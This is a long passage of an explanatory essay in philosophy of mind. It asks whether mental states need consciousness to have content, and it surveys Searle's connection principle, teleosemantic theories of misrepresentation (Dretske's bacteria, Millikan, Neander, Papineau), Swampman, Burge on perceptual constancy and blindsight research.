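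Nicholas Georgalis denies that phenomenal intentionality exists. He thinks its defenders wrongly treat thoughts as if they were sensations. How an itch feels is central to what an itch is, but someone who attends to her thought that Paris is in France may find no comparable feeling that makes it about Paris. Georgalis doesn't conclude that content is independent of consciousness, because he thinks a person is aware, from her own point of view, of what she is thinking about, even if this awareness has no particular feel. So his objection doesn't support the claim that a machine with no point of view can have states that are about anything.

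### What the sleeping keeper believes

All these philosophers have to account for the keeper's belief while he sleeps. Searle says that the keeper's brain is in a state that could produce the conscious thought that the lamp burns paraffin, and that this potential gives the belief its content. Christopher Peacocke objects that a disposition to have conscious thoughts isn't enough for belief. A man may sincerely think that women are as capable as men whenever the question comes up, but treat every woman he works with as incompetent. Most people would say that he has a sexist belief, although he consciously thinks the opposite.

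A further problem is how unconscious beliefs cause actions. A woman chatting to a friend puts sugar in her coffee because she believes it will make the coffee sweet, though the thought never crosses her mind. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that Searle can't explain this. If her belief has no aspectual shape while it is unconscious, it is hard to see how its being about sweetness could have led her to reach for the sugar. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, similarly objects that a state keeps its aspectual shape when it is actually conscious, but not merely because it could be. Searle can reply that the same neurons moved her hand and would produce the conscious thought. But then what the belief is about seems to play no part in moving her hand.

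Uriah Kriegel, developing a suggestion of Colin McGinn's, thinks unconscious states may get their content from interpretation. In his example, a woman says she is flying to the capital of Georgia and boards a plane to Atlanta. We are entitled to interpret her as believing that Atlanta is the capital of Georgia, because this makes sense of what she does. An interpretation also has content, so an unconscious one needs a further interpretation. The series stops only with a conscious interpretation, which on McGinn's view doesn't need interpreting because it presents its content to the person who has it. These interpreters give a belief its content, whereas the inspector who read the keeper's log checked whether existing content was accurate.

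Kriegel (2007), in *Intentional Inexistence and Phenomenal Intentionality*, turns this into the general claim that all unconscious representation derives from conscious representation. On his later view, an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter, perfectly rational and knowing every other relevant fact, would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. This avoids the odd result that the sleeping keeper's belief depends on whether anyone happens to be interpreting him. The ideal interpreter doesn't have to exist, so the keeper could live alone on his rock and still believe that his lamp burns paraffin.

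Angela Mendelovici looks instead to how people understand themselves. She thinks conscious thoughts contain much less than we suppose. When someone thinks that her brother is a bachelor, the idea of being unmarried may not figure in her experience at all. But if asked, she would agree that this is what she means by "bachelor", and in that derived sense she represents him as unmarried. Mendelovici doesn't regard derived representation as genuine intentionality. She also denies that standing beliefs, which a person has even when she isn't thinking about them, are intentional states.

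Galen Strawson takes a similar view. He writes that "to have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state", but to be disposed to be in one. If so, the sleeping keeper is in no state that could be accurate or inaccurate about the lamp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement with Searle may be partly about words, since both sides think that a standing belief is a disposition to have conscious states. But the disagreement still affects what we can call accurate. Strawson would have to say that the sleeping keeper's false belief about when the lamp went out is a disposition to think something false.

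Tim Crane and David Pitt disagree about whether beliefs are ever conscious. Crane thinks they aren't, because beliefs last. For thirty years the keeper believed that his lamp burned paraffin, even while he was asleep, and no conscious episode lasts that long. When the belief seems to come to mind, Crane thinks the keeper is making a conscious judgement with the same content. That judgement is good evidence of what he believes, but the belief continues after the judgement ends.

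Pitt replies that a sleeping person doesn't literally believe anything. He compares attributing a belief to a sleeper with saying that a sleeping woman sings well. She isn't singing, but she sings well when she does. Likewise, saying that the sleeping keeper believes his lamp burns paraffin roughly means that he consciously affirms it when he consciously considers the matter. On Pitt's view, that conscious affirming is believing. He adds that Crane seems to accept that content comes from experience, and so has trouble explaining how a belief that is never conscious can have content.

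Crane's view is closer to how people ordinarily talk. When we say that a patient under anaesthetic believes her operation will help, we don't mean that she would affirm this if she woke up. We also explain what people do by beliefs they aren't considering, as with the sugar, and Pitt's comparison with singing doesn't obviously cover this. Eric Schwitzgebel's account, which also counts dispositions to act, handles such cases more easily. But Crane can't explain a belief's content by consciousness within the belief, so he needs another explanation. Pitt avoids that problem by giving up the idea that we have beliefs while we sleep.

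### What could be conscious "in principle"?

Searle's principle requires an unconscious state to be accessible to consciousness in principle, but it isn't clear what that means. He discusses people who want water but have a blockage that stops the desire from ever becoming conscious. He thinks their desire still meets this requirement because they have the same brain state that gives the rest of us a conscious desire for water.

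Ned Block replied with an example about pronunciation. In many dialects, people pronounce the "g" in "finger" but not the one in "singer", roughly because "singer" comes from the verb "sing". They don't seem to have memorised a list, because when told that "to bling" is to look under tables, they call someone who does it a "blinger", without the extra "g". Perhaps they are following an unconscious rule, which Searle's connection principle excludes. But Block imagines a more conscious species whose members have the same brain state and are aware of following the rule. By Searle's own reasoning, we have a blockage that they lack, and our rule is accessible in principle too. One could tell the same story about any unconscious rule, so the principle no longer excludes anything. Searle could say that only what human brains normally do is relevant, but then whether one person's brain state had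 content would depend on what happens in other people.

Block also asks what Searle means by "conscious". If a conscious state is one that is available for reasoning and report, there is little reason to accept the principle, since a state can become unavailable for report without any change in what it is about. If a conscious state is one that there is something it is like to be in, Searle has to show that no such experience accompanies the processes he calls unconscious. Someone who drives to work on "automatic pilot" may remember nothing of the trip, but perhaps there was something it was like to see each red light. Searle rejects the first meaning and agrees with Block about the driver, who must have been conscious of the road at the edge of her attention or she would have crashed. The driver's case doesn't show that processes further from speech and memory, such as the brain's handling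 of grammar, involve no experience.

In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore argue that every way of stating the Connection Principle makes it either harmless or implausible. If it means only that we can conceive of any unconscious state being conscious, a linguist who believes in unconscious rules of grammar can agree. She could even allow that a pill might one day let people observe their own grammatical processing. If it means that some conscious state could have the same content as the unconscious one, she can agree to that as well, because linguists consciously think about rules of grammar in their work.

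Fodor and Lepore think the principle threatens cognitive science only if it means that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious. They doubt that each could have been, because of what happens when a word is on the tip of someone's tongue. She can't recall the word, but her guesses share its first letter, number of syllables and stress pattern more often than chance would predict. On one standard explanation, the brain has a unit for each word, with an activation level between 0 and 1. Raised activation below a certain threshold influences her guesses, and the word comes to mind when activation crosses that threshold.

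Fodor and Lepore hold that a mental state's effects help make it the kind of state it is, and a unit below the threshold has very different effects from one above it. So having a word on the tip of one's tongue may be a state that couldn't have been a conscious remembering of the word, just as a whisper perhaps couldn't have been a shout, even if both had the same content. They admit they don't know whether this is so, but the connection principle, as they state it, rules out any such state, and they see no reason to believe that there are none.

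Searle can answer the tip-of-the-tongue case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when he argues for the principle, he usually means that an unconscious state is a disposition to produce a conscious one. A word on the tip of the tongue easily meets that condition because it often does come to mind, even if the remembering is a different state. This makes the principle more plausible but again raises the question of what it excludes. If a pill could make people aware of their grammatical processing, that processing could also lead to conscious states under the right conditions. Searle would need to say which conditions count and why content should depend on them.

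### Intentional zombies

Fodor and Lepore also consider a version of the principle that applies to whole creatures. They call a creature an intentional zombie if it has intentional states but no conscious states and no capacity for any. The principle might rule out only intentional zombies. They find this plausible but think it poses no threat to cognitive science, because all the unconscious states that psychologists and linguists actually propose belong to people and animals that, as far as anyone knows, are conscious at least sometimes.

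The case against Searle gives only limited support to the view that machines can have intentional states. Kriegel finds two claims in Searle's work. The first is that every unconscious intentional state could become conscious. The second is that only a being that could have conscious intentional states can have any intentional states at all. Showing that people follow rules they could never become aware of refutes only the first claim. The same is true of evidence that brain-damaged patients respond correctly to things they report not seeing. A language model that is never conscious would need a separate defence, because it has no conscious states for its other states to be connected with.

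Fodor and Lepore may have conceded too much. They themselves complain that Searle never explains why content should depend on consciousness rather than on "relative humidity or time of day". If they are right, he hasn't explained why intentional zombies are impossible either, and we have only a sense that they are. They also note that every current attempt to explain content in natural terms assumes that a state can meet the conditions for content without thereby being conscious. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996), for example, answers Searle with Ruth Millikan's theory that content depends on biological function. If any such theory succeeds, there is no obvious reason why an intentional zombie couldn't exist.

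On Kriegel's views about interpretation, whether a non-conscious being's states can have content depends on who has to do the interpreting. In the version he develops from McGinn, a world of zombies contains no content, because nobody in it is conscious and so the chain of interpretations never ends. If the interpreter is an ideal one who needn't exist, the states of a zombie or an unconscious machine could have content as long as such an interpreter would ascribe it to them. Their content would still derive from consciousness, but only from that of a possible being, so the zombie or machine wouldn't have to be conscious itself.

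Even if meaning requires consciousness, consciousness may not be enough for it. The man in the Chinese room is fully conscious and looks closely at every character, but the characters mean nothing to him. To understand them, he needs to learn what they are used for or how they relate to things outside the room, and being more alert wouldn't teach him that. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can answer that his experience still has content of its own, since it presents the characters as having certain shapes and can be wrong about them. But that content doesn't include what the characters mean, so adding consciousness to a computer wouldn't be enough to make it understand Chinese. An unconscious system might also be able to have whatever else the man needs.

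## How could a state with no consciousness behind it be wrong?

A fish that flees from a boat is mistaken if its internal state is about whales, but not if it is just about large dark shapes. Philosophers who think a wholly unconscious creature can be wrong have to explain what makes the state about one rather than the other, without appealing to anyone's experience. They usually look at what causes the state, what it makes the creature do, and how the creature came to have it.

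### If a state represents whatever causes it

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the problem with a woman called Joan. Cats usually cause her to believe that there is a cat nearby, but one evening a small fox causes the same belief. Most people would say that she has mistaken a fox for a cat. But if her belief represents whatever causes it, its content is that there is a cat or a small fox nearby, which is true. Anything else that caused the belief would also become part of its content, so Joan could never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B".

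Philosophers often discuss the problem using frogs, which flick out their tongues at small, dark, moving things. Suppose that over one afternoon, a detector in a frog's visual system fires 90 times at flies and 10 times at moving lead pellets, and the frog snaps at all of them. On a purely causal reading, each firing represents "a fly or a pellet", so none of the 100 firings is an error. On a function-based reading, the content depends on what the detector is for. If it is for catching flies, each firing represents a fly, and 10 of the 100 are false.

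If the causal reading counts only the most common cause, then what counts as an error depends on how often each cause occurs. While flies are the most common cause, the firings represent flies, and firing at a pellet is an error. But if someone rolled 200 pellets past the frog the next day, pellets would become the most common cause, and the frog would be wrong whenever it snapped at a fly. More sophisticated theories rely on statistical relations between inner states and the world. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián argue that even these theories don't fully solve the problem of error, because they rely only on information.

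### Dretske's bacteria

Dretske held that a thermometer represents temperature because it has the function of indicating it, and he applied the same account to minds. In his strict sense of "indicate", a state indicates rain only if it is raining and, given certain background conditions, the probability of rain when the state occurs is 1. But a thing can have the function of indicating rain and fail to perform it, which makes error possible. The philosopher Feser (2010) illustrates this with a faulty doorbell. We still take its ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, because that is what doorbells are for.

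A doorbell gets its function from people, so its intentionality is derived. In his paper "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske looked for what he called "nature's way of making a mistake". He considered ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. Oxygen harms these bacteria, and the magnets, which line up with magnetic north, guide them down to sediment that contains little of it. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it up towards the surface and die.

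This looks like a mistake that no human purpose created, but Dretske saw that whether it is a mistake depends on the magnets' function. If their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they have misrepresented the water above. If it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, they have done so correctly, even though the bacteria die. Evolutionary history doesn't obviously support one description over the other, because ancestral bacteria found the sediment by following magnetic north.

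A similar difficulty arises for human vision. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object several feet away. She takes herself to be looking at something she can sit on, not at a pattern of light, even though her visual system detects the chair by detecting light at her eyes. A theory of content has to explain why her state is about the chair rather than the light.

Dretske's solution relied on learning. Suppose an animal can learn any number of new ways to detect the same predator, by its smell, its footprints or the alarm of another species. No fixed list of cues covers everything that might come to trigger the animal's "predator" state, but all the cues indicate the predator. Dretske concluded that only creatures that can learn in this way have states with definite content, which excludes the bacteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this seems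 too strict, since it would also exclude innate perceptual systems. Dretske later appeared to give up learning as a general requirement for content, though he still thought it necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

The biology is also less tidy than the example. In the laboratory, magnetic bacteria respond to high oxygen by swimming north in the northern hemisphere and south in the southern. In the wild, this would take them down in both hemispheres. According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), researchers in New England found a species that does the opposite. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* reports that the finding casts doubt on the standard theory of what the behaviour accomplishes. If content depends on function, biologists could be wrong about what a bacterium's state represents, just as they could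 be wrong about what an organ does.

### What the user of a signal needs

Ruth Millikan's paper "Biosemantics" (1989) takes a different approach to the bacteria. She distinguishes the system that produces a representation from the system that uses it, which she calls the consumer. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The beaver that slaps is the producer, and the beavers that dive are the consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer might be the visual system and the consumer the system that controls the muscles.

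Millikan finds a signal's content in two steps. She first identifies how the consumer's response helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. She then works out what the world had to be like, when the signal occurred, for the response to help in that way. Diving helped ancestral beavers when there was danger and otherwise wasted their energy. A splash therefore represents danger at that place and time, and it is false if there is no danger.

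The method can also give much more detailed contents. A honey bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a waggle dance. The length and direction of one part of the dance vary with the distance and direction of the nectar, and the other bees fly accordingly. A dance that sends them to an empty field is false, and we can say where the nectar would have had to be for it to be true. Following the magnets helped the bacteria's ancestors only when it led them to low oxygen, so on this approach the bar magnet does cause a mistake.

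A signal can even be false most of the time. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, discusses vervet monkeys, which have a distinct alarm call for eagles and look up when they hear it. Papineau supposes, without claiming that it is true of real vervets, that nearly all their eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that a monkey loses 1 unit whenever it looks up, which always saves it from an eagle, and 100 units if it ignores a real eagle. If one call in 50 is a response to an eagle, a monkey that looks up at every call loses 50 units over 50 calls, and a monkey that never looks up loses 100. The monkey does better by looking up every time, although 49 of the 50 calls are false.

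Papineau thinks these calls represent eagles, even though clouds are their most common cause, because only eagles make looking up worthwhile. He compares the calls with sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs even though almost all of them die without doing so.

Papineau denies that representation requires a conscious interpreter. McGinn holds that a chain of interpretations has to end with a conscious one. Papineau replies that a monkey that hears a call interprets it by looking up, which isn't another representation and so doesn't need interpreting. He accepts that conscious states represent things but denies that they do so because of what it is like to be in them.

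Papineau argues that a false belief can lead to success without performing its biological function. A thirsty monkey might set off for a stream that has dried up but find a pool on the way. Papineau says that the monkey got its water by luck, because the belief's function was to match the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and it failed to do that. A harder case for him is the idea that most people overestimate their social standing and are more enterprising as a result. If this is why they have the belief, it benefits them because it is false. Papineau answers that such a belief has two functions, to raise self-esteem and to guide action towards whatever the person wants. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 will be disappointed if her belief that she is popular is false. For Papineau, only the guiding function determines the belief's content. That fits how we ordinarily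 judge such beliefs, but it means the theory can't simply equate truth with usefulness.

### What does the frog's detector represent?

On Millikan's theory, the frog's detector represents food, because its ancestors needed food when they snapped. Karen Neander disagrees, because she thinks that a sensory state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to, and that a system can respond only to what affects it. A fly's nutritional value doesn't affect the light that reaches the frog's eye, so no frog could detect it, and natural selection couldn't have favoured frogs for doing so. It favoured them for detecting small, dark, moving things, which were often food.

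Neander also has an answer to the problem of the chair. Roughly, she says that a state R represents C, rather than something nearer such as the light from C, if:

1. natural selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. it favoured responding to the nearer thing because that was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

Frogs evolved to respond to light because that let them respond to small moving objects, not the other way round.

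Both theories allow error, but they differ on which cases are errors. The pellets are small, dark and moving, so on Neander's view a frog that snaps at one has represented it accurately. But some frogs with brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Suppose our imaginary frog suffers such damage that evening and its detector fires five more times, at a hand. The errors are then as follows.

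| Reading | What a firing represents | Errors in first 100 | Errors in all 105 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Purely causal | a fly or a pellet (later, also a hand) | 0 | 0 |
| Millikan | frog food | 10 | 15 |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | 0 | 5 |

The first hundred firings contain no errors on either the causal reading or Neander's. But error is impossible on the causal reading, whereas on Neander's the first response to the hand was already an error.

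Paul Pietroski invented creatures called the kimu to show that Millikan's theory gives the wrong contents. The kimu couldn't see colours until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state and climb a hill every morning to watch the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks the state represents red, but on Millikan's theory it represents the absence of snorf. The kimu might never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag among some snorf, they would walk straight towards it.

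Millikan accepts the result and says that what a state represents need not be what triggers it. Papineau adds that the story is persuasive because we imagine the kimu with eyesight like ours. If they also used the state to find apples and avoid blood, it would represent red even on his theory. If the state only kept them away from predators, it seems less strange to say that it represents "no snorf here".

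*How Frogs See the World* proposes deciding between such theories by which contents fit the best scientific explanations of what animals do, rather than by intuition. It argues that Millikan's theory fails because it leaves out the properties of being small, dark and moving. A researcher does seem to need those properties to explain why a frog snaps at pellets. It is less clear that she needs them to explain why frogs have the detector at all, and food matters to that explanation.

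Even on an account like Papineau's, it isn't obvious which effect in a chain determines what a state represents. Catching a fly helps a frog only if the fly reaches its stomach and is digested, so the detector might represent a fly, something to fill the stomach or a source of nutrients. Papineau answers by appealing to a part's specific function, the first effect it has the job of producing. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, so it hasn't failed if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates. In the same way, the frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught the fly, even if the frog can't swallow it, so the detector represents a fly.

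Other philosophers accept that the frog's state has no single definite content, and Daniel Dennett thinks this is harmless. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* warns that accepting it for frogs might commit us to accepting it for many unconscious human states, which cognitive science treats as having definite contents. However, a state can be wrong even if its content is somewhat indefinite. When the detector fires at the hand, its state is false whether it represents food, flies or small dark things. It is unclear whether the state is false when the detector fires at the pellets, much as it is unclear whether a shade between red and orange is red.

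A different objection concerns states that are always wrong in the same way. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012), Mendelovici points out that there may be no colours, at least as we experience them. If so, our colour experiences have never been accurate. It is hard to see how a state could acquire the function of detecting a property that nothing has ever had. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2014) replies that function-based theories can accommodate most cases of reliable misrepresentation and that the rest aren't objectionable. The false alarms are an easy case for this reply because some alarms were true. It is much harder to use past usefulness to explain a state that has never been accurate.

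### Functions from learning

Teleosemantics is the family of views on which a state's content depends on its function. Most teleosemantic theories allow functions to come from learning as well as evolution, because evolved functions alone could not easily explain how we represent things our ancestors never encountered, such as traffic lights. On Dretske's account, as Stich explains it, an inner state already happens to indicate some condition. Through conditioning, the state comes to cause a certain movement because it indicates that condition, and indicating the condition then becomes its function.

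A rat might hear a tone whenever there is food behind a door. At first the tone produces a brain state that doesn't make the rat push the door. After many rewards, the state makes the rat push it open. If the experimenter then plays the tone when there is no food, the state counts as false because of what the rat learned over a few weeks, rather than because of how rats evolved.

Shea (2018) builds a more general theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a system that has representations meets three conditions:

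- It produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised the outcome. Design by somebody else can take the place of this history.
- The system produces the outcome by means of internal parts that bear useful relations to the world.

One such relation is correlation, as when activity in the frog's brain tends to occur when prey is nearby. Another is structural correspondence, as when the relations between parts of a map match the relations between places. Unlike Millikan, Shea doesn't need to divide a system neatly into a producer and a consumer, so his theory is easier to apply to a brain in which everything seems to affect everything else.

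These conditions aren't very demanding. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't produce that outcome robustly, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. The theory therefore seems to imply that many plants and bacteria have representations, and Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing does.

### Perceptual constancy

The philosopher Tyler Burge sees this as a reason to reject teleosemantics. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he allows that we could state accuracy conditions for the responses of plants or thermostats, but he calls such conditions "trivial". According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he objects that they don't help explain anything. We can explain why a plant bends towards the light by describing how light affects its cells, and saying that the plant represented the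 light's direction correctly adds nothing to that explanation.

Burge thinks representation begins with perception, where psychologists can't explain an animal's states just by describing what stimulates its surface. This is because perception involves perceptual constancies, which are capacities to perceive something as the same although the stimulation it causes keeps changing. When a man walks from three metres away to six, his image on an observer's retina shrinks to about half its height, but he doesn't appear to shrink, because her visual system allows for the distance.

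The height of the image is roughly proportional to the man's height divided by his distance. For a 1.8-metre man six metres away, that ratio is 1.8 ÷ 6 = 0.3. If the visual system takes him to be six metres away, it arrives at the right height, 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 metres. If misleading cues make it take the distance to be three metres, it arrives at 0.9 metres, half his real height. The system registered the size of the image correctly, but the resulting state is inaccurate because it is about the man's height. The calculation does not depend on whether carrying it out feels like anything.

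According to the *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), Burge thinks that representations by their nature have conditions for being correct or incorrect, and that psychology can use the notion of representation without reducing it to biological function. He also rejects the view that a creature must itself represent whatever makes its perception objective. *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* reports his complaint that this view demands too much intellect of the creature. An animal can see how far away a rock is without having the idea of an external world.

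Perceptual warrant is what entitles a perceiver to rely on what she sees. *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* notes that, on Burge's account, a perceptual state can provide this warrant without visual consciousness. Warrant is different from accuracy, since someone can be entitled to trust a perception that is wrong. But Burge also holds that perceptual states have their contents because of their relations to the environment, and someone who accepts this doesn't need consciousness to explain why those states can be inaccurate.

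Some defenders of teleosemantics think that representations in bacteria do explain something. Others have made their theories stricter. Peter Schulte suggests that a sensory state is a representation only if the system that produces it has constancy mechanisms. He can then accept Burge's verdict on plants and still explain content by function. His condition also makes the bacteria a poor example of misrepresentation, but the man who seems to have shrunk could be used instead.

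### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman walks, talks and greets Davidson's friends, who notice no difference. But he has no ancestors and no past. If functions come from history, his parts have no functions, and on the standard teleosemantic theories his brain states have no content. On those theories, if he says on a sunny day that it is raining, he hasn't said or thought anything false.

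Many people find this unbelievable. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses their intuition by adapting Shylock's questions from *The Merchant of Venice*: doesn't Swampman have eyes, hands and senses, eat the same food as we do, and laugh when tickled?

Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is false. In 1700, people could easily imagine water that wasn't H2O, but since water is H2O, there couldn't have been any. Similarly, if having content means having the right history, a Swampman with thoughts is impossible, however easy he is to imagine. Neander adds that in nature anything as intricate as an eye is a product of selection, so we automatically assume that Swampman's eyes have a function.

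Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can reply in the same way when asked about merely possible unconscious minds, and the reply has a similar drawback for both sides. For Papineau, if a being without the right history could have content, then content doesn't consist in having that history. Schulte argues that admitting this possibility defeats the aim of reducing content to function.

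A theory of function can also drop the appeal to history. Bence Nanay holds that a part has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman would have functions from the start. Critics have attacked this account. Shea's theory is a compromise in which contributions to a system's own survival can ground functions. Swampman would begin with none but might acquire some once his behaviour had helped to keep him alive.

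Swampman presents a further problem if consciousness depends only on a person's present physical state. He would then be conscious as soon as he appeared, and a tomato would look red to him. He would therefore seem to be in a state that can be accurate or inaccurate. Dretske denied that consciousness depends only on present physical state. Neander and Papineau accept that someone could be conscious without having any genuine intentional states. That would make Swampman the reverse of an intentional zombie, and defenders of phenomenal intentionality will see him as a reason to look for content in experience.

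But the Swampman case tests only whether content requires a history. To show that an unconscious creature can be wrong, a philosopher needs only the weaker claim that the right history is enough for content. She could accept that Swampman has thoughts despite having no history, and still hold that the frog's detector counts as misfiring because of what such detectors did for the frog's ancestors.

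### Is a function a real standard?

It is harder to see how a history could make anything incorrect. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. The pumping helped ancestral animals survive, and some of them left descendants with hearts. All of this is a series of causes and effects. A heart that stops breaks no law of nature, and neither does a rock that rolls downhill, so perhaps the stopped heart is a failure only because we call it one.

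Defenders of teleosemantics answer that natural selection, not human judgment, makes pumping the heart's function. Hearts exist today because earlier ones pumped blood, not because they made a noise. A heart too damaged to pump still belongs to a type that exists for this reason, so it has a function that it can't perform. They admit that this standard is purely descriptive and implies nothing about what anyone *ought* to do. On their view, when a frog snaps at a pellet, its state is wrong because it doesn't match the condition that explains why frogs have such states, though the frog isn't to blame.

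Robert Cummins gives another account of functions, in which a part's function is what it contributes to some activity of the whole that we want to analyse. This account doesn't depend on the part's history, but it makes it hard to say that a part has malfunctioned. A damaged heart that contributes nothing to circulation would have no such function to fail at. Some philosophers reply that biology can manage without the idea of malfunction, or that a malfunction is just something statistically unusual. The second reply wouldn't work for the monkeys' alarms, which are usually false, or for sperm, which usually fail to fertilise an egg.

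Biologists seem to find the idea of a mistake useful. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*, argue that mistakes by living things are a unifying feature of biology and that studying them leads to fruitful experiments. But an organism can do the wrong thing without representing anything falsely. When an immune system attacks harmless pollen, for example, it isn't obvious that the body contains a false statement about pollen.

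Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that simple creatures respond to signs and that natural selection explains why, but they deny that these signs have any content. They think only creatures with language have states that are true or false. *Radicalizing Enactivism?* replies that this is a dispute about words and asks whether they would mind if we called the signs "schmepresentations" instead.

The dispute is only partly verbal, because if the signs have no content, the frog's response has failed but nothing in the frog was false. The bee dance is a good test of which description is better. To explain where the bees go, we have to say which place the dance indicates, even when there is no nectar there. Saying only that their flight failed doesn't explain its direction, since a flight in any other direction might have failed too. Content therefore seems to help explain what the bees do in a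 way that it doesn't help in the case of the pollen.

### Accuracy without belief

If any of these theories is right, an unconscious state can have an accuracy condition without a person giving it one, and can fail to meet that condition. The state would then have a modest kind of original intentionality. Searle could still say that this is only as-if intentionality unless the state is accessible to consciousness, but he would then have to say what the explanation of the bees leaves out.

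None of this yet gives the frog a belief. Papineau reports that frogs seem to have no central system for making decisions. They use one channel of information to catch prey, another to avoid obstacles, and a third to jump away from looming threats. Damage to the visual system can disrupt one of these abilities and leave the others intact. The information that there is a fly to the left can make a frog snap, but it can't help the frog do anything else. The lighthouse keeper's belief that his lamp burns paraffin, by contrast, could lead him to order more fuel, keep matches away from the tank, or answer a visitor's question.

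Dretske was more willing to credit animals with beliefs, at least animals that learn. According to Stich, he counted a representation that shapes behaviour through conditioning as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". The imaginary rat would then have something like a belief that there is food behind the door. But its state is still very different from most human beliefs, which can be about tomorrow, democracy or quarks. Tomorrow hasn't happened yet, so it can't have caused our thoughts about it. Quarks are everywhere, so natural selection can't have favoured our ancestors for telling places with quarks from places without them.

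Millikan answers that a mechanism can pass on its function to new products. An octopus has a mechanism for matching its skin to its surroundings. When it settles on a seabed that no octopus has ever visited, the new pattern on its skin has the function of hiding it there. The mechanisms by which people learn and combine concepts may give functions to new thoughts in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes sophisticated thought as the most serious difficulty for teleosemantics, but adds that no other naturalistic theory has yet made clear how such thought works either.

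## What does unconscious perception in people and animals show?

A man known to researchers as GY lost almost all of the primary visual cortex in the left half of his brain in a traffic accident when he was eight. That region processes vision on a person's right side. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), quotes GY as saying that he lost all vision on that side and used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet when experimenters show GY something moving on his blind side and ask him to guess its direction, he is right almost every time in some conditions, even though he denies being aware of it.

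Psychologists call this ability blindsight. Block imagines an idealised version of a patient like GY. GY usually answers only when an experimenter makes him guess, whereas Block's patient simply finds himself knowing that there is a line in his blind area. If GY really experiences nothing on his right, then some state of his brain is accurate about the world without his being aware of what it represents.

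### How to test someone who says he sees nothing

A person who thinks he saw nothing won't volunteer an answer, so experimenters make him choose between two. They might show him a line and ask whether it was horizontal or vertical, or flash a light during one of two marked periods and ask whether it came in the first or the second. Someone guessing at random has about a 3% chance of getting 60 or more right out of 100, and about a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting 70 or more. A high score therefore means that information about the line or light influenced his answers.

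*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes experiments that Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues ran with a patient called DB, which may have been the first of their kind. When DB moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, he did only slightly better than chance. He did much better when he reached for the place with a finger, especially if the light was large. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one.

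*Unconscious knowledge* distinguishes patients who report no awareness of any kind from those who report an awareness that isn't visual. It also mentions a patient who walked around obstacles in a room without being asked to guess where they were.

### Does GY see nothing, or very little?

Phillips thinks blindsight is poor and unusual conscious vision that patients are too cautious to report. His argument relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well someone detects something from how readily they say it is there.

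An example with invented numbers shows how a patient can report few flashes yet usually identify when they occurred. Suppose the average strength of the response in his visual system is 2 when there is a flash and 0 when there is none, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If he says "yes, I saw something" only when the strength exceeds 3, he will report about 16 flashes in 100. But if he has to say which of two periods contained the flash, he can pick the one with the stronger response, however weak it was, and he will be right about 92% of the time. With a threshold of 1 he would report about 84 flashes in 100, even though his vision had not improved.

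GY seems to be this cautious. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured his criterion, how far his threshold lies above the midpoint between the two averages. It was about 2 when he had to answer yes or no, the same as for the cautious patient above, and about 0 when he had to choose between two periods.

Weiskrantz objected that a patient can do equally well on his sighted and blind sides and still report awareness only on the sighted side. Phillips answers that people can do a task equally well in different ways. A colour-blind driver can tell from the lamp's position that a traffic light means stop, and someone who can't recognise shapes can tell from its colour. They do equally well but have different experiences. So GY might have experiences on his blind side that let him answer correctly but don't strike him as seeing.

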